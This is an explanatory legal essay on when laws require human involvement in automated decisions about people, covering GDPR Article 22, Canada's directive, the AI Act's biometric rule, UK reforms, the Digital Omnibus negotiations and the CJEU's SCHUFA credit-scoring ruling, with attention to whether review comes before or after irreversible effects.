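# When the law requires a human decision: severity thresholds for automated decisions, and whether they capture irreversible effects

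## How a law decides when a human must decide

Several laws let software decide minor matters about people on its own but require a human once the effects become serious enough. Lending is the standard example. A person applies for a loan on a bank's website, and a program checks the answers against a credit score and the bank's own records, then refuses the loan within seconds without any employee reading the application. The law has to specify when an employee must read it.

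Bygrave (2000) recounts in *Minding the machine* that in 1992 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, thought a bank could approve loans on an automatic risk assessment alone. For refusals, the Commission wanted some protection for the applicant. Its example was a bank that holds back the final answer until someone has made a "flesh and blood" study of the case. The program and the data may be the same whether the loan is approved or refused, so the need for a person depends on how the outcome affects the applicant. Later laws have mostly kept that idea, but they differ on how bad the outcome has to be, who judges that, and whether the person reviews the case before or after the refusal is sent.

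### Deciding and helping to decide

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes or largely determines. The definition includes "largely determines" because much software only scores, ranks or flags people, and an official or employee then signs the decision.

Canada's federal government regulates its own use of such software through the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The accompanying *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (Government of Canada, 2025) distinguishes full from partial automation. Automation is full when the system makes the decision about a client on its own. It is partial, also called decision support, when the system contributes to the decision, for instance by giving an officer information, producing an assessment that influences the officer, or settling one step in a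 series that leads to the final decision. Even a summary of a client's file counts as partial automation if an officer reads it before ruling on eligibility.

The Canadian directive does not cover software that only does arithmetic or applies a fixed legal criterion, such as a program that rejects people under 18 because the regulation excludes them. Bygrave draws a similar line for the EU law of the 1990s, using the example of a cash machine. Refusing cash because the account is empty does not involve evaluating the customer, but refusing it because of an automated analysis of the customer's payment history does, and the rule could cover that refusal.

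Some laws cover only full automation, so whether a system makes a decision or only helps a person make it can determine whether the law applies. Article 22 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, protects people against decisions "based solely on automated processing". Bygrave, discussing the same word in the law that the GDPR replaced, proposes that a decision is "solely" automated when no person exercises any real influence on the outcome, because a literal reading would cover no decisions at all, since people write the programs. Under Bygrave's reading, a decision signed by an official is still solely automated if nobody actively assessed the result before it became a decision.

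The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since amended its version to include a similar idea. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. For involvement to be meaningful in practice, the person needs the authority, competence, information and time to change the outcome.

Two cases show that a law limited to "solely" automated decisions can leave out systems with serious effects. Between 2015 and 2020, the UK Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, with nationality as one factor. The level determined how closely an officer examined the application. When two organisations challenged the tool as discriminatory, the Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them", then withdrew it in August 2020 before a court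 could hear the case. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) discusses this case alongside the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, in which the algorithm also produced risk assessments rather than decisions. The accusations that followed drove thousands of families into debt and led the authorities to place more than a thousand children in care.

Palmiotto concludes that a rule limited to solely automated decisions misses most of the ways in which public bodies use these systems. Her evidence comes mainly from migration and asylum, so it does not settle how often the same gap opens in banking or employment. The Dutch case is enough, though, to establish that the harm can be extreme while a human remains formally in charge. (The EU Court of Justice has narrowed the gap for some credit scores, in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling.)

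Canada's directive applies to both full and partial automation, even where an officer makes the final decision. A department therefore cannot leave the directive's scope by adding a person to the process. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, does not apply when a person has real influence over the outcome.

### Trigger and consequence

Human review takes time, and few people would want an official to approve every automatic renewal of a library card, so lawmakers require it only for some decisions. In a checklist on human intervention, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026), who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, states that high-risk processing needs more formal and robust oversight, while lower risks may justify lighter oversight.

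To turn that principle into a rule, a lawmaker has to specify a trigger and a consequence. The trigger sets out which effects on a person are serious enough for the rule to apply, and the consequence sets out what a human must then do. The severity threshold is the level or kind of effect at which the human role begins.

Lawmakers have written triggers in different forms. The GDPR uses a general test of significance, namely whether a decision has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. In Canada, a questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, produces a score that places a system at one of four impact levels. One rule in the EU's AI Act applies to a type of system, remote biometric identification (identifying people, typically at a distance, by comparing a face or other bodily data with a database). It covers every identification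 that the deploying organisation wants to act on. Nobody has to assess how much a particular match matters, because the legislature decided that in advance for all of them. The explanatory recital, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, justifies the rule by the "significant consequences for persons" of an incorrect match.

The form of the trigger also determines who judges severity. Under a general standard, the bank must first decide whether its refusals are significant enough to trigger the rule, and a regulator or court may disagree much later, if a case ever reaches one. In Canada, the senior official responsible for the programme must complete the assessment before the system goes into production. In both arrangements, the organisation that wants to automate is the first to judge how serious automation would be. The biometric rule doesn't leave that judgement to the organisation,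 but it treats trivial and grave matches alike.

The consequences differ just as much:

- A human makes the final decision. At Canada's levels III and IV, software may assess an application for a benefit, but an officer has to decide it.
- Humans confirm a result before anyone acts on it. Under the AI Act, two trained employees would each have to verify a face match before security staff could turn the visitor away.
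- A human reviews the decision afterwards, if the person asks. The refused borrower writes to the bank, and an employee looks at the application again.

Final decision and confirmation are both forms of prior approval, because nothing takes effect until a human has decided or agreed. Under review on request, the decision takes effect first, and a human reviews it only if the person affected asks. This may protect the person less than it seems to. Bygrave notes that under the EU law of the 1990s, an organisation facing a successful objection only had to critically re-examine the criteria behind the decision, not change them or add others.

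### Before or after

Suppose the applicant wanted the loan for a newer car. If an employee reviews the refusal a week later, finds a mistake and approves the loan, the applicant has lost a week. But if she wanted the loan for a house and the seller would not wait, somebody else owns the house by then. The same review corrects the bank's decision but does not put her back where she would have been. That effect is irreversible, however careful the reviewer is, because the review came too late.

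Prior approval avoids this problem if the human catches the mistake. However, it takes a person's time in every case above the threshold, including those the software got right. Review on request takes far less time because a human looks only at cases where someone complains, but it depends on people knowing that there is something to complain about. Palmiotto writes that the Home Office's visa tool remained unknown until 2020, after about five years of use. Applicants could hardly have asked a human to review a risk level they did not know existed.

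The GDPR requires human involvement before some decisions and makes it available after others. Article 22 generally bars organisations from subjecting people to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, so a human must take a real part before the decision is made. It allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, where EU or national law authorises it, or where the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the decision may be fully automated, but the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain suitable safeguards of its own.

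The GDPR does not specify when a human has to step in. A right to contest a decision presupposes that the decision has been made, so a bank that can rely on the contract exception may send out the refusal first and have an employee look at it if the applicant objects. This is close to the reverse of what the Commission suggested in 1992. Bygrave read the equivalent safeguard in the earlier law more strictly and presumed that the person must be able to speak before any final decision.

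### From 1978 to the GDPR

Bygrave traces the idea of reserving some decisions for humans to France's data protection law of 1978, which dealt with decisions involving an appraisal of human conduct. Judges could not base such decisions even partly on automatic processing of data describing a person's profile or personality. Government bodies and private organisations could use that kind of processing as long as they did not rely on it alone. People also had a right to know and dispute the data and the logic behind results used against them. The restrictions depended on whether the decision appraised someone's conduct and on who made it, not on how badly it might affect the person.

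Portugal and Spain adopted provisions of this kind in the early 1990s, but few other countries did. Severity became a criterion while the EU was drafting its Data Protection Directive. The Commission's 1990 proposal still followed the French pattern and covered decisions involving an assessment of conduct. Its 1992 draft covered decisions "adversely affecting" a person. Article 15 of the final directive, adopted in 1995, covered decisions that produce legal effects or significantly affect the person. It applied only to decisions based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate aspects of that person, such as creditworthiness or performance at work.

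The Commission gave two main reasons. In 1990 it argued that people lose the ability to influence powerful institutions if those institutions base their decisions on a "data shadow" alone. In 1992 it added that a computer's result looks objective and incontrovertible, so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. Both reasons concern how institutions reach decisions, and neither depends on whether the effects can be undone. The significance test that emerged from this drafting also contains no reference to reversibility.

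Article 15 let national legislators choose the form of protection, which affected when it applied. Belgium prohibited the automated decisions it covered, while Norway gave people a right to object, so an automated decision could go ahead until someone objected. Bygrave thought the provision was important in principle but fragile in practice, and compared it to a house of cards because it didn't apply unless all of its several conditions were met.

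The GDPR replaced the directive but kept its basic structure. Its wording no longer requires the processing to evaluate personal aspects, and it refers to effects that are "similarly" significant to legal ones. Palmiotto reports that European data protection authorities read Article 22 as a general prohibition that applies whether or not the person invokes it.

That text is still in force, although in November 2025 the Commission proposed restructuring Article 22 as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The digital rights network EDRi found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the change appeared to have been removed from an early compromise text among the member states. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, and White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026) that negotiations on a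 final text cannot begin until the European Parliament has settled its own position.

The biometric rule is much newer and does not yet apply. It is in paragraph 5 of the AI Act's article on human oversight, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page has the article's current text. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a separate amending law already in force, sets the rule's starting date at 2 December 2027. The table uses the 2023 text of the Canadian directive.

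| Rule | Trigger | Who applies the test | Human role | Before or after the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | The organisation making the decision, subject to regulators and courts | A real part in the decision; under the contract and consent exceptions, intervention on request | Before, as the default; usually after, under those exceptions |
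| Canada's directive | Impact level III or IV | The department using the system, through a scored questionnaire | An official makes the final decision | Before |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | An identification by a remote biometric system, with possible exemptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum | The legislature, in advance, by naming the type of system | At least two competent people separately verify and confirm the match | Before |

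## "Legal or similarly significant effects": the GDPR's test

Article 22 of the GDPR, headed *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, sets its severity threshold in paragraph 1. Paragraph 2 lists three exceptions, paragraph 3 sets minimum safeguards for two of them, and paragraph 4 restricts the use of sensitive data. None of the other three paragraphs contains a second severity test, so a refused store card and a refused mortgage follow the same rules if both cross the threshold.

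### The rule in paragraph 1

Article 22(1) gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, including those based on profiling, that produce legal effects for them or "similarly significantly" affect them. Profiling is the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics, such as predicting whether they will repay a loan. The right applies only if there is a decision, no human had a real part in it, and its effect is legal or similarly significant. If any condition fails, the rest of the GDPR still applies to the data.

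The meaning of "decision" is also unclear. Article 22 no longer mentions the evaluation of personal aspects, as the 1995 directive did. According to the legal commentary *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a decision still requires at least some evaluation, because Recital 71 suggests so. (A recital is a numbered explanatory passage at the start of an EU law that guides interpretation but is not binding.) On this view, opening a door after a fingerprint comparison involves no decision about the person, while applying a simple if-then rule in a billing program may involve one.

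The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), is less inclined to count applying a simple rule as making a decision. Its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), gives the example of a business that chooses in advance which payment cards to accept. The software that then rejects a card only applies a decision that a human has already made. But a lettings platform makes a decision when it assesses someone's rental history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour and then blocks the lease, because it evaluates the person.

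Paragraph 1 is worded as a right, but the data protection authorities treat it as a prohibition. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, notes that the EU Court of Justice endorsed that approach in its SCHUFA ruling. A bank therefore must qualify for an exception before it switches the program on.

### Contract, law and consent

The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the organisation. The scope of this exception depends heavily on the meaning of "necessary", since a bank employee could in principle read almost any loan application.

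The Article 29 Working Party's guidelines on automated decision-making and profiling (WP251), finalized in February 2018, give the fullest official interpretation of this test. The Working Party brought together the EU's national data protection authorities until May 2018, when the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) replaced it and endorsed the guidelines. The guidelines do not bind courts, but they come from the authorities that enforce the GDPR.

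The Working Party read "necessary" narrowly, so automation does not qualify if an organisation could reach the same goal by effective and less intrusive means. It gives the example of an employer who receives tens of thousands of applications for one job. Automation may be necessary there if the employer cannot practically find suitable candidates without first using software to sift out irrelevant applications. A lender that handles a few dozen mortgage applications a week would find it much harder to argue that automation is necessary.

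The prohibition also does not apply where EU or national law authorises the decision. Recital 71 gives the monitoring and prevention of fraud and tax evasion as an example. The GDPR leaves the choice of safeguards to the legislature.

Finally, an organisation may rely on the person's explicit consent. Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, so a bank that offers no other way to apply for a loan may struggle to show that its customers had a choice.

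### A human only if the person asks

Paragraph 3 sets the minimum safeguards for the contract and consent exceptions: human intervention, a chance to put one's point of view and a way to contest the decision. Recital 71 also lists specific information and an explanation of the decision, neither of which is in paragraph 3.

The list does not apply to decisions authorised by law. The Irish Data Protection Commission writes in its summary for the public, *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, that the safeguards for all three exceptions "may include" the right to human intervention. "May" is correct for decisions authorised by law, since the legislature could choose other protections, but it is too weak for contract and consent, where the right is compulsory.

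This is still only a right to ask for human review, and a more serious effect does not entitle the person to an earlier or better one. No human has to look at the case beforehand. If the applicant who wants to buy a house receives an automated refusal under the contract exception, she has to notice that software made the decision (the GDPR obliges the bank to tell people that it decides in this way) and then write to the bank. The bank generally has one month to act on her request, and can take two more if the request is complex. Article 22 does not oblige it to suspend the refusal in the meantime.

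Article 22 becomes stricter only in paragraph 4, which applies because of the kind of data used, not the gravity of the outcome. Decisions under any of the exceptions may not be based on special categories of personal data, such as data about health, ethnic origin or political opinions, unless the person has explicitly consented to that use or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. Both cases require suitable safeguards. So an insurer that uses someone's medical history to set a small surcharge faces a stricter rule than a bank that uses payment records to refuse a mortgage.

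### What the effects have to be

A decision has a legal effect if it changes a person's legal rights, legal status or position under a contract. The Working Party's examples include cancelling a contract, granting or refusing a social benefit such as child or housing benefit, and refusing entry to a country. The ICO's examples for the UK are similar and include tax liabilities and fines.

For legal effects, the amount at stake does not seem to matter. "Significantly" qualifies only the other effects, so a fine of thirty euros counts as a legal effect just as a fine of thirty thousand does. This part of the GDPR's test therefore does not measure severity, since any change in someone's legal position meets it.

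Article 22 also does not require the effect to be adverse, unlike the Commission's 1992 draft, and the Working Party's example about benefits covers granting them as well as refusing them. On a literal reading, a bank needs an exception even to approve loans automatically, because an approval leads to a contract. This may rarely matter, because approved borrowers have little reason to complain.

A similarly significant effect matters about as much to a person as a legal effect, but leaves their legal position unchanged. Recital 71 gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and e-recruiting practices without any human intervention. Most people have no legal right to a loan or a job, so a refusal takes away an opportunity rather than a right, but the recital treats that loss as similarly significant.

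Two examples do not go far, and the Working Party tried to state what they have in common. The effect must be "sufficiently great or important to be worthy of attention". In WP251 this means that the decision must have the potential to do one of the following:

- significantly affect the person's circumstances, behaviour or choices;
- have a prolonged or permanent impact on the person;
- at its most extreme, lead to exclusion or discrimination.

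The items are alternatives, joined by "or", so an effect need not be permanent to qualify. For example, a decision that badly disrupts someone's finances for a fortnight can qualify although its effect is neither prolonged nor discriminatory.

Is it enough on its own? The list taken by itself suggests that it is. But the list explains what makes an effect great or important enough to deserve attention, and some permanent effects are plainly too small for that. Suppose a shop's software assigns each customer, once and for all, to one of two versions of its newsletter. The assignment is permanent and nobody would call it significant. The sensible reading is that duration adds weight to an effect that already matters somewhat. The guidelines do not say how much weight, and they put "prolonged" beside "permanent" as if the difference had no consequences. (Whether a permanent effect in this sense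 is also an irreversible one is a separate matter.)

The Working Party conceded that the threshold is difficult to state precisely. It listed four kinds of decision that could meet it: those affecting someone's financial circumstances, such as eligibility for credit; those affecting access to health services; those that deny someone a job or put them at a serious disadvantage; and those affecting access to education, such as university admission. All four are defined by what a person stands to lose, regardless of how long the loss lasts.

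### Near the line

Advertising is the standard borderline case. Software makes enormous numbers of decisions about which advertisement to show each website visitor, with no human involved. If all of these decisions counted as significant, Article 22 would apply to most of the commercial internet.

The Working Party thought that, in many typical cases, targeted advertising does not have a legal or similarly significant effect. Its example is an advertisement for a mainstream online fashion shop, shown to women in the Brussels region aged 25 to 35 who are likely to be interested in fashion. Targeted advertising could have such an effect depending on how intrusive the profiling is (whether it follows people across websites and devices, for instance), what people expect and want, how the advertisement reaches them, and whether the advertiser exploits knowledge of their vulnerabilities. Someone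 in financial difficulty who regularly sees advertisements for high-interest loans may take one out and fall further into debt. The automated step is the same as in the fashion example, but the effect can be more serious because of the audience and the product.

By the same reasoning, a personalised price doesn't have a significant effect merely because another customer pays less, but it could if it is high enough to prevent someone from buying the goods or service.

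The ICO's draft gives a similar pair of examples, which are also useful outside the UK because British law has kept the words "similarly significant". A video service that recommends films based on what a customer has watched makes solely automated decisions, but they typically do not affect the customer enough to cross the threshold. An online children's game that profiles its players and offers them personalised advantages to keep them playing is likely to cross it. Both systems use profiling to influence how people spend their time, but for the ICO the deciding factor is that the game manipulates children by using their behavioural patterns to prolong play.

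A decision can meet the GDPR's threshold even if it can be reversed. If software blocks a bank account because it wrongly suspects fraud, the bank can lift the block as soon as it finds the mistake, perhaps within days. The ICO still considers that this can be a significant decision, because it affects the customer's finances and may have knock-on effects.

For doubtful cases the ICO lists the areas of life to consider:

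- financial circumstances;
- employment;
- health;
- education;
- housing;
- essential services;
- reputation;
- behaviour;
- choices.

A decision that affects any one item on the ICO's list may be significant. The list is longer than the Working Party's four fields and usefully adds reputation and housing. But it omits the Working Party's criterion of prolonged or permanent impact, so an organisation that worked through it carefully would never have to consider how long an effect lasts or whether anyone could undo it.

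These illustrations come from regulators, not courts, and the ICO's are provisional. The ICO updated its guidance on 31 March 2026 to reflect the new UK legislation and labelled it a draft, and the label was still there in July 2026.

As the advertising and gaming examples show, significance depends on the individual, but an organisation has to design its system before it knows who the individuals are. A loan advertisement may be harmless to most readers but ruinous to a few. The ICO says an organisation should apply the safeguards to all its decisions unless it is confident that it can accurately separate the people who will be significantly affected from those who will not. This cautious rule favours the person affected, and it is easier to follow when the safeguard is a review on request than when a human has to take part in every decision.

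### The UK keeps the test and relaxes the rule

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Article 22A calls a decision "significant" if it produces a legal effect for the person or has a similarly significant effect. The Act thus kept the threshold that the UK inherited from the EU but changed the rules for decisions that meet it.

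The EU prohibits solely automated decisions above the threshold unless an exception applies, whereas the UK now permits them unless one of two restrictions applies. First, an organisation may base a significant decision on special categories of data without meaningful human involvement only if the person has explicitly consented to the processing of all the data used, or if there is a ground of substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. Second, organisations may not rely on "recognised legitimate interests" for these decisions. These are purposes that UK law approves in advance, and the ICO explains that an organisation relying on them need not assess the impact on people's rights.

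An ordinary loan application usually involves neither. A British bank therefore no longer has to show that automation is necessary for the contract, or get explicit consent to it, before letting a program refuse the loan. The bank still needs a lawful basis for using the data, as for any other processing, and must have safeguards in place.

The UK's rule consists mainly of those safeguards. The bank must give the applicant information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The safeguards apply to every significant decision that is solely automated, including decisions authorised by law, so they cover more decisions than paragraph 3 of the EU's article. But they all operate after the decision or at the person's request. For ordinary data, the threshold now largely determines when a person can request a review, rather than when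 a human must be involved beforehand.

Article 22D also lets the Secretary of State change the threshold by making regulations providing that a described type of decision does or does not have a similarly significant effect. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations. A minister could use the power to settle a dispute, for example by declaring that freezing a bank account always counts. A minister could also use it to take a class of decisions out of the rule, even if those decisions affect some people badly. The power covers only "similarly significant" effects, not legal effects.

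The Act has a separate, narrower test for the police and other law enforcement bodies, under which a legal or similarly significant effect must be "adverse". This is close to the Commission's 1992 draft, which protected only people who stood to lose.

The law enforcement rules also provide for a review that the person does not have to request. An authority may withhold the usual safeguards, including information about the decision, when this is necessary to protect an investigation or public security, for example. It must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. A suspect who does not know about a decision cannot ask for a review, so Parliament made the review automatic. The human review still comes after the decision, but it avoids the main weakness of review on request. The Act does not give a refused borrower any similar automatic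 review.

### The Digital Omnibus

In its Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025, the Commission kept the EU's significance test but proposed two changes to the rule attached to it.

The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the wording alongside the member states' first amendments to it. The new paragraph would have replaced the right not to be subject to certain decisions with a rule that such a decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only where a contract, a law or explicit consent allowed it. The contract exception would have applied "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise" than by automated means alone.

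In a position paper, EDRi (2026) objected to both changes. It argued that the first would weaken a structural safeguard by turning a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions, and that the second would significantly widen organisations' discretion. Automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, and human intervention could become a formality. In *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), AK Europa, the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, also criticised the move away from a general ban.

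The two objections are not equally strong. "Forbidden except in cases A, B and C" permits the same decisions as "allowed only in cases A, B and C". The wording might still affect how courts and regulators treat doubtful cases, because they tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, and a right gives the individual something to invoke. That worry is reasonable, but the effect is hard to predict.

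The change to the contract exception is more concrete. On the Working Party's reading, a bank has to consider whether it could reach the same goal by less intrusive means, most obviously by having an employee read the file. The Commission's text would have removed the need to compare automation with human review. An accompanying recital would still have called for the least intrusive of several equally effective solutions, but only among automated ones. The bank would have had to show that it needed to assess the applicant's credit, but not that the assessment had to be fully automated. More refusals would then have fallen under the contract exception, which requires human involvement only if the applicant requests it.

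Supporters see this as a merit. Barczentewicz, whose organisation, the International Center for Law & Economics, submitted comments on the package, calls it the Commission's "most useful clarification" of Article 22. He has a point, because the contract exception would cover almost nothing if the mere possibility of a human decision defeated it, and legislators presumably meant it to cover something. But the Working Party's reading does not go that far, since its example of the employer with tens of thousands of applicants turns on whether human assessment is practical, not whether it is conceivable.

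The proposal then went to the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, the proposal to weaken Article 22 was "no longer present" in the first compromise text, of February 2026.

That was true of the February draft, but part of the change returned in April, when the Council's presidency, then held by Cyprus, circulated a second compromise. The Council of the EU's explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a text that preserves the prohibition with limited exemptions, as several governments had demanded. It also describes a Recital 38 under which a decision by software alone can be necessary for a contract even if there are other ways to make the decision. The governments had moved the Commission's idea about contracts from the article to the explanatory recitals.

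The Council of the EU's draft negotiating mandate of 22 June, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), keeps that arrangement. Its Article 22 puts the exceptions into the same paragraph as the rule and renumbers the safeguards without otherwise changing them. Recital 38 states that an organisation may fully automate a decision even if a human could also have made it.

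How much protection remains depends on how much weight courts give Recital 38. A recital cannot override an article, but "necessary" is open to interpretation, and a court looking for guidance would find that this recital addresses exactly that question. EDRi's relief in the spring was premature on this point, because if Recital 38 becomes law, the Working Party's narrow reading will be difficult to maintain, and banks and employers will probably get most of what the Commission wanted to give them.

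Barczentewicz complains of the opposite, that the Council left too much to the data protection authorities. He points out that the draft makes the EDPB responsible for guidelines on the criteria for profiling decisions under Article 22. This change looks smaller than he suggests. The GDPR already gives the EDPB that task for decisions under the exceptions in paragraph 2, and the draft moves those exceptions into paragraph 1, so the amendment mainly corrects a cross-reference.

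The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, under the Irish presidency, and the Council of the EU announced it in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). That article and White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* focus on personal data, cookies and AI training and do not mention Article 22. The June draft is therefore the best available guide to what the governments want for automated decisions, though they may have changed it since.

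The European Parliament has not yet adopted its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Its industry and civil liberties committees share the file, and Barczentewicz describes the civil liberties committee's lead negotiator, Marina Kaljurand, as openly sceptical of the package. In March 2026 the EU's heads of government urged both institutions to agree on all such packages by the end of the year, but on Parliament's timetable this one will miss that deadline. As of December 2026, Article 22 remains in force as adopted in 2016, including its requirement that automation be necessary for the contract, and no recital loosens that requirement.

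## SCHUFA: when a score is already the decision

A bank that refuses a loan often relies on a score that another company calculated. In Germany that company may be SCHUFA, a private credit agency that collects data about consumers and sells lenders information on their creditworthiness. SCHUFA does not grant loans. If only the bank's refusal counts as a decision, Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply to SCHUFA, and it may not apply to the bank either if an employee has a real say in the refusal.

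The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected this division of roles in *OQ v Land Hessen* (Case C-634/21, 7 December 2023), the first case in which it interpreted Article 22. The court ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

### The refused loan

A lender refused a loan to a woman identified only as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some entries she believed were wrong.

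SCHUFA disclosed her score and described in broad terms how it calculates scores. A score predicts how likely someone is to behave in a certain way, such as repaying a loan. SCHUFA assigns the person to a group of people with comparable characteristics and assumes that she will behave as they did. It refused to disclose which factors it had used and how it had weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It also maintained that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions about contracts.

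OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, and she appealed to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which referred two questions to the CJEU in October 2021. The Wiesbaden court first asked whether calculating a score is already a solely automated decision under Article 22 when a third party draws strongly on the score in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. If not, it wanted to know whether the GDPR prevented Germany from setting its own additional conditions for the use of scores. The CJEU answered yes to the first question, so it did not have to answer the second.

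More than five years passed between the complaint and the ruling, during which SCHUFA argued that it had erased the disputed score. The case concerned OQ's requests to access her data and have it erased. No court in these proceedings had to decide whether she should have received the loan.

### The Court's three conditions

The Court took the three conditions of Article 22(1) in turn: a decision, sole automation, and legal or similarly significant effects.

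The GDPR does not define "decision". The Court read the word broadly because Article 22 covers acts that significantly affect a person as well as acts that change her legal position, and because under Recital 71 a decision "may include a measure". It concluded that the term is wide enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness as a probability.

The Court dealt with the second condition in a single paragraph. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the Wiesbaden court's question described the calculation as automated. The Court looked only at how SCHUFA produced the score, so whether anyone at the bank had read OQ's application made no difference to this condition. Noguera (2024), in *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, writes that a bank employee made the final decision, but the Court made no such finding and did not need to. She also reports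 that before the ruling, companies generally understood that Article 22 did not apply if a person made the final decision, even if that person relied heavily on an automatic score.

The CJEU considered the bank's behaviour under the third condition. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases" when the score is insufficient. The CJEU concluded from this that the score affects the person at least significantly. It did not decide whether the score also has legal effects.

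This part of the reasoning conflates how far the score determines the outcome with how much the outcome matters to the person. The finding about refusals is evidence only of the score's influence. Nathan Genicot remarks in *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that the Court seems to have reversed the first and third conditions, since it considered the credit context when asking whether there was a decision and the score's influence when asking about its effects. The Court did not ask how large the loan was, what OQ wanted it for or whether another bank would have lent her the money. It had little reason to, because Recital 71 already names the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision with legal or similarly significant effects.

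The ruling therefore considerably widened what counts as a decision but barely changed what counts as a significant effect. Suppose a shop buys credit scores and sends a five-euro voucher to everyone above a cut-off. The score determines who gets a voucher, but missing out hardly matters. Nothing in the judgment suggests that Article 22 would cover the voucher, because a significant effect is still a separate condition. In *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, Boardman and Lölfing, lawyers at Bird & Bird, likewise read the ruling as limited to cases where a provider's input carries heavy weight and could also significantly affect people.

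The Court supported its interpretation by arguing that treating SCHUFA's calculation as only a preparatory step would leave a gap in protection. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. OQ could not demand that information from SCHUFA if SCHUFA had not made a decision. The bank generally could not give it to her, even if it had made an automated decision, because it does not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

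This argument is strongest when one organisation calculates the score and another uses it, but with the UK Home Office's visa tool, the same department calculated the risk level and decided the application. To bring such a tool within the ruling, an applicant would probably have to show that a high risk level nearly always led to a refusal. An applicant who cannot obtain those figures gets no help from the ruling. The SCHUFA ruling therefore only partly closes the gap that Palmiotto described in public administration.

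### What the agency then has to do

Because Article 22 is a prohibition, an agency whose scores count as decisions must qualify for one of the exceptions.

The Wiesbaden court considered Paragraph 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, which permits the use of a score only if the data are demonstrably relevant under a scientifically recognised statistical method. The provision also bars scores based only on address data and restricts which unpaid debts may count. A debt counts, for example, if a court has confirmed it in a final judgment, or if the debtor has received at least two written reminders and a timely warning and has not contested it.

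These are substantial protections, but Paragraph 31 regulates the use of a score, and the CJEU had just held that calculating the score can itself be the decision. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the provision was compatible with Article 22. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court, but noted that if the provision was incompatible, SCHUFA would have no legal basis and would be breaching the prohibition.

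Boardman and Lölfing suggest that an agency could also argue that the contract exception applies because the lender and the applicant need the score to conclude their contract. They think consent would be harder to rely on, since applicants would probably suffer for refusing and so could not be said to consent freely. The CJEU did not rule on either possibility.

The judgment also sets minimum safeguards for decisions authorised by law, although Article 22 seems to leave those safeguards to the legislature. Relying on Recital 71, the Court held that the authorising law must provide at least the three rights that apply under the contract and consent exceptions, so human intervention on request is now part of the minimum under every exception. The law must also oblige the organisation to use appropriate statistical methods, minimise errors and prevent discrimination.

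That human works for the organisation that made the decision, so if SCHUFA made it, a SCHUFA employee has to review the case. The employee can correct a wrong entry and have the score recalculated but cannot grant the loan. The judgment does not oblige the bank to reopen an application because the score has changed, so an applicant who wanted to buy a house may benefit from the correction only when applying for the next loan.

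Other rules affect how long a person's past counts against her. In two joined cases decided on the same day, which Boardman and Lölfing also discuss, SCHUFA had stored information about people whom a court had released from their remaining debts. Germany's public insolvency register published this information for six months, but SCHUFA kept it for three years under a code of conduct that the responsible authority had approved. The CJEU held that the agency could not justify keeping the data longer than the public register did. This may help a former bankrupt more than a review of each score, since an agency that has deleted the entry can no longer use it. But the rule comes from the GDPR's provisions on lawful processing and erasure and does not depend on the significance test.

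### How strong is "strongly"?

The Court did not say how much weight a lender must give a score to draw "strongly" on it. Elsewhere in the judgment, it refers to a score that plays a "determining role", which is not equivalent, because a factor can strongly influence a result without determining it. The Court's only factual support is the finding that insufficient scores lead to refusals in almost all cases.

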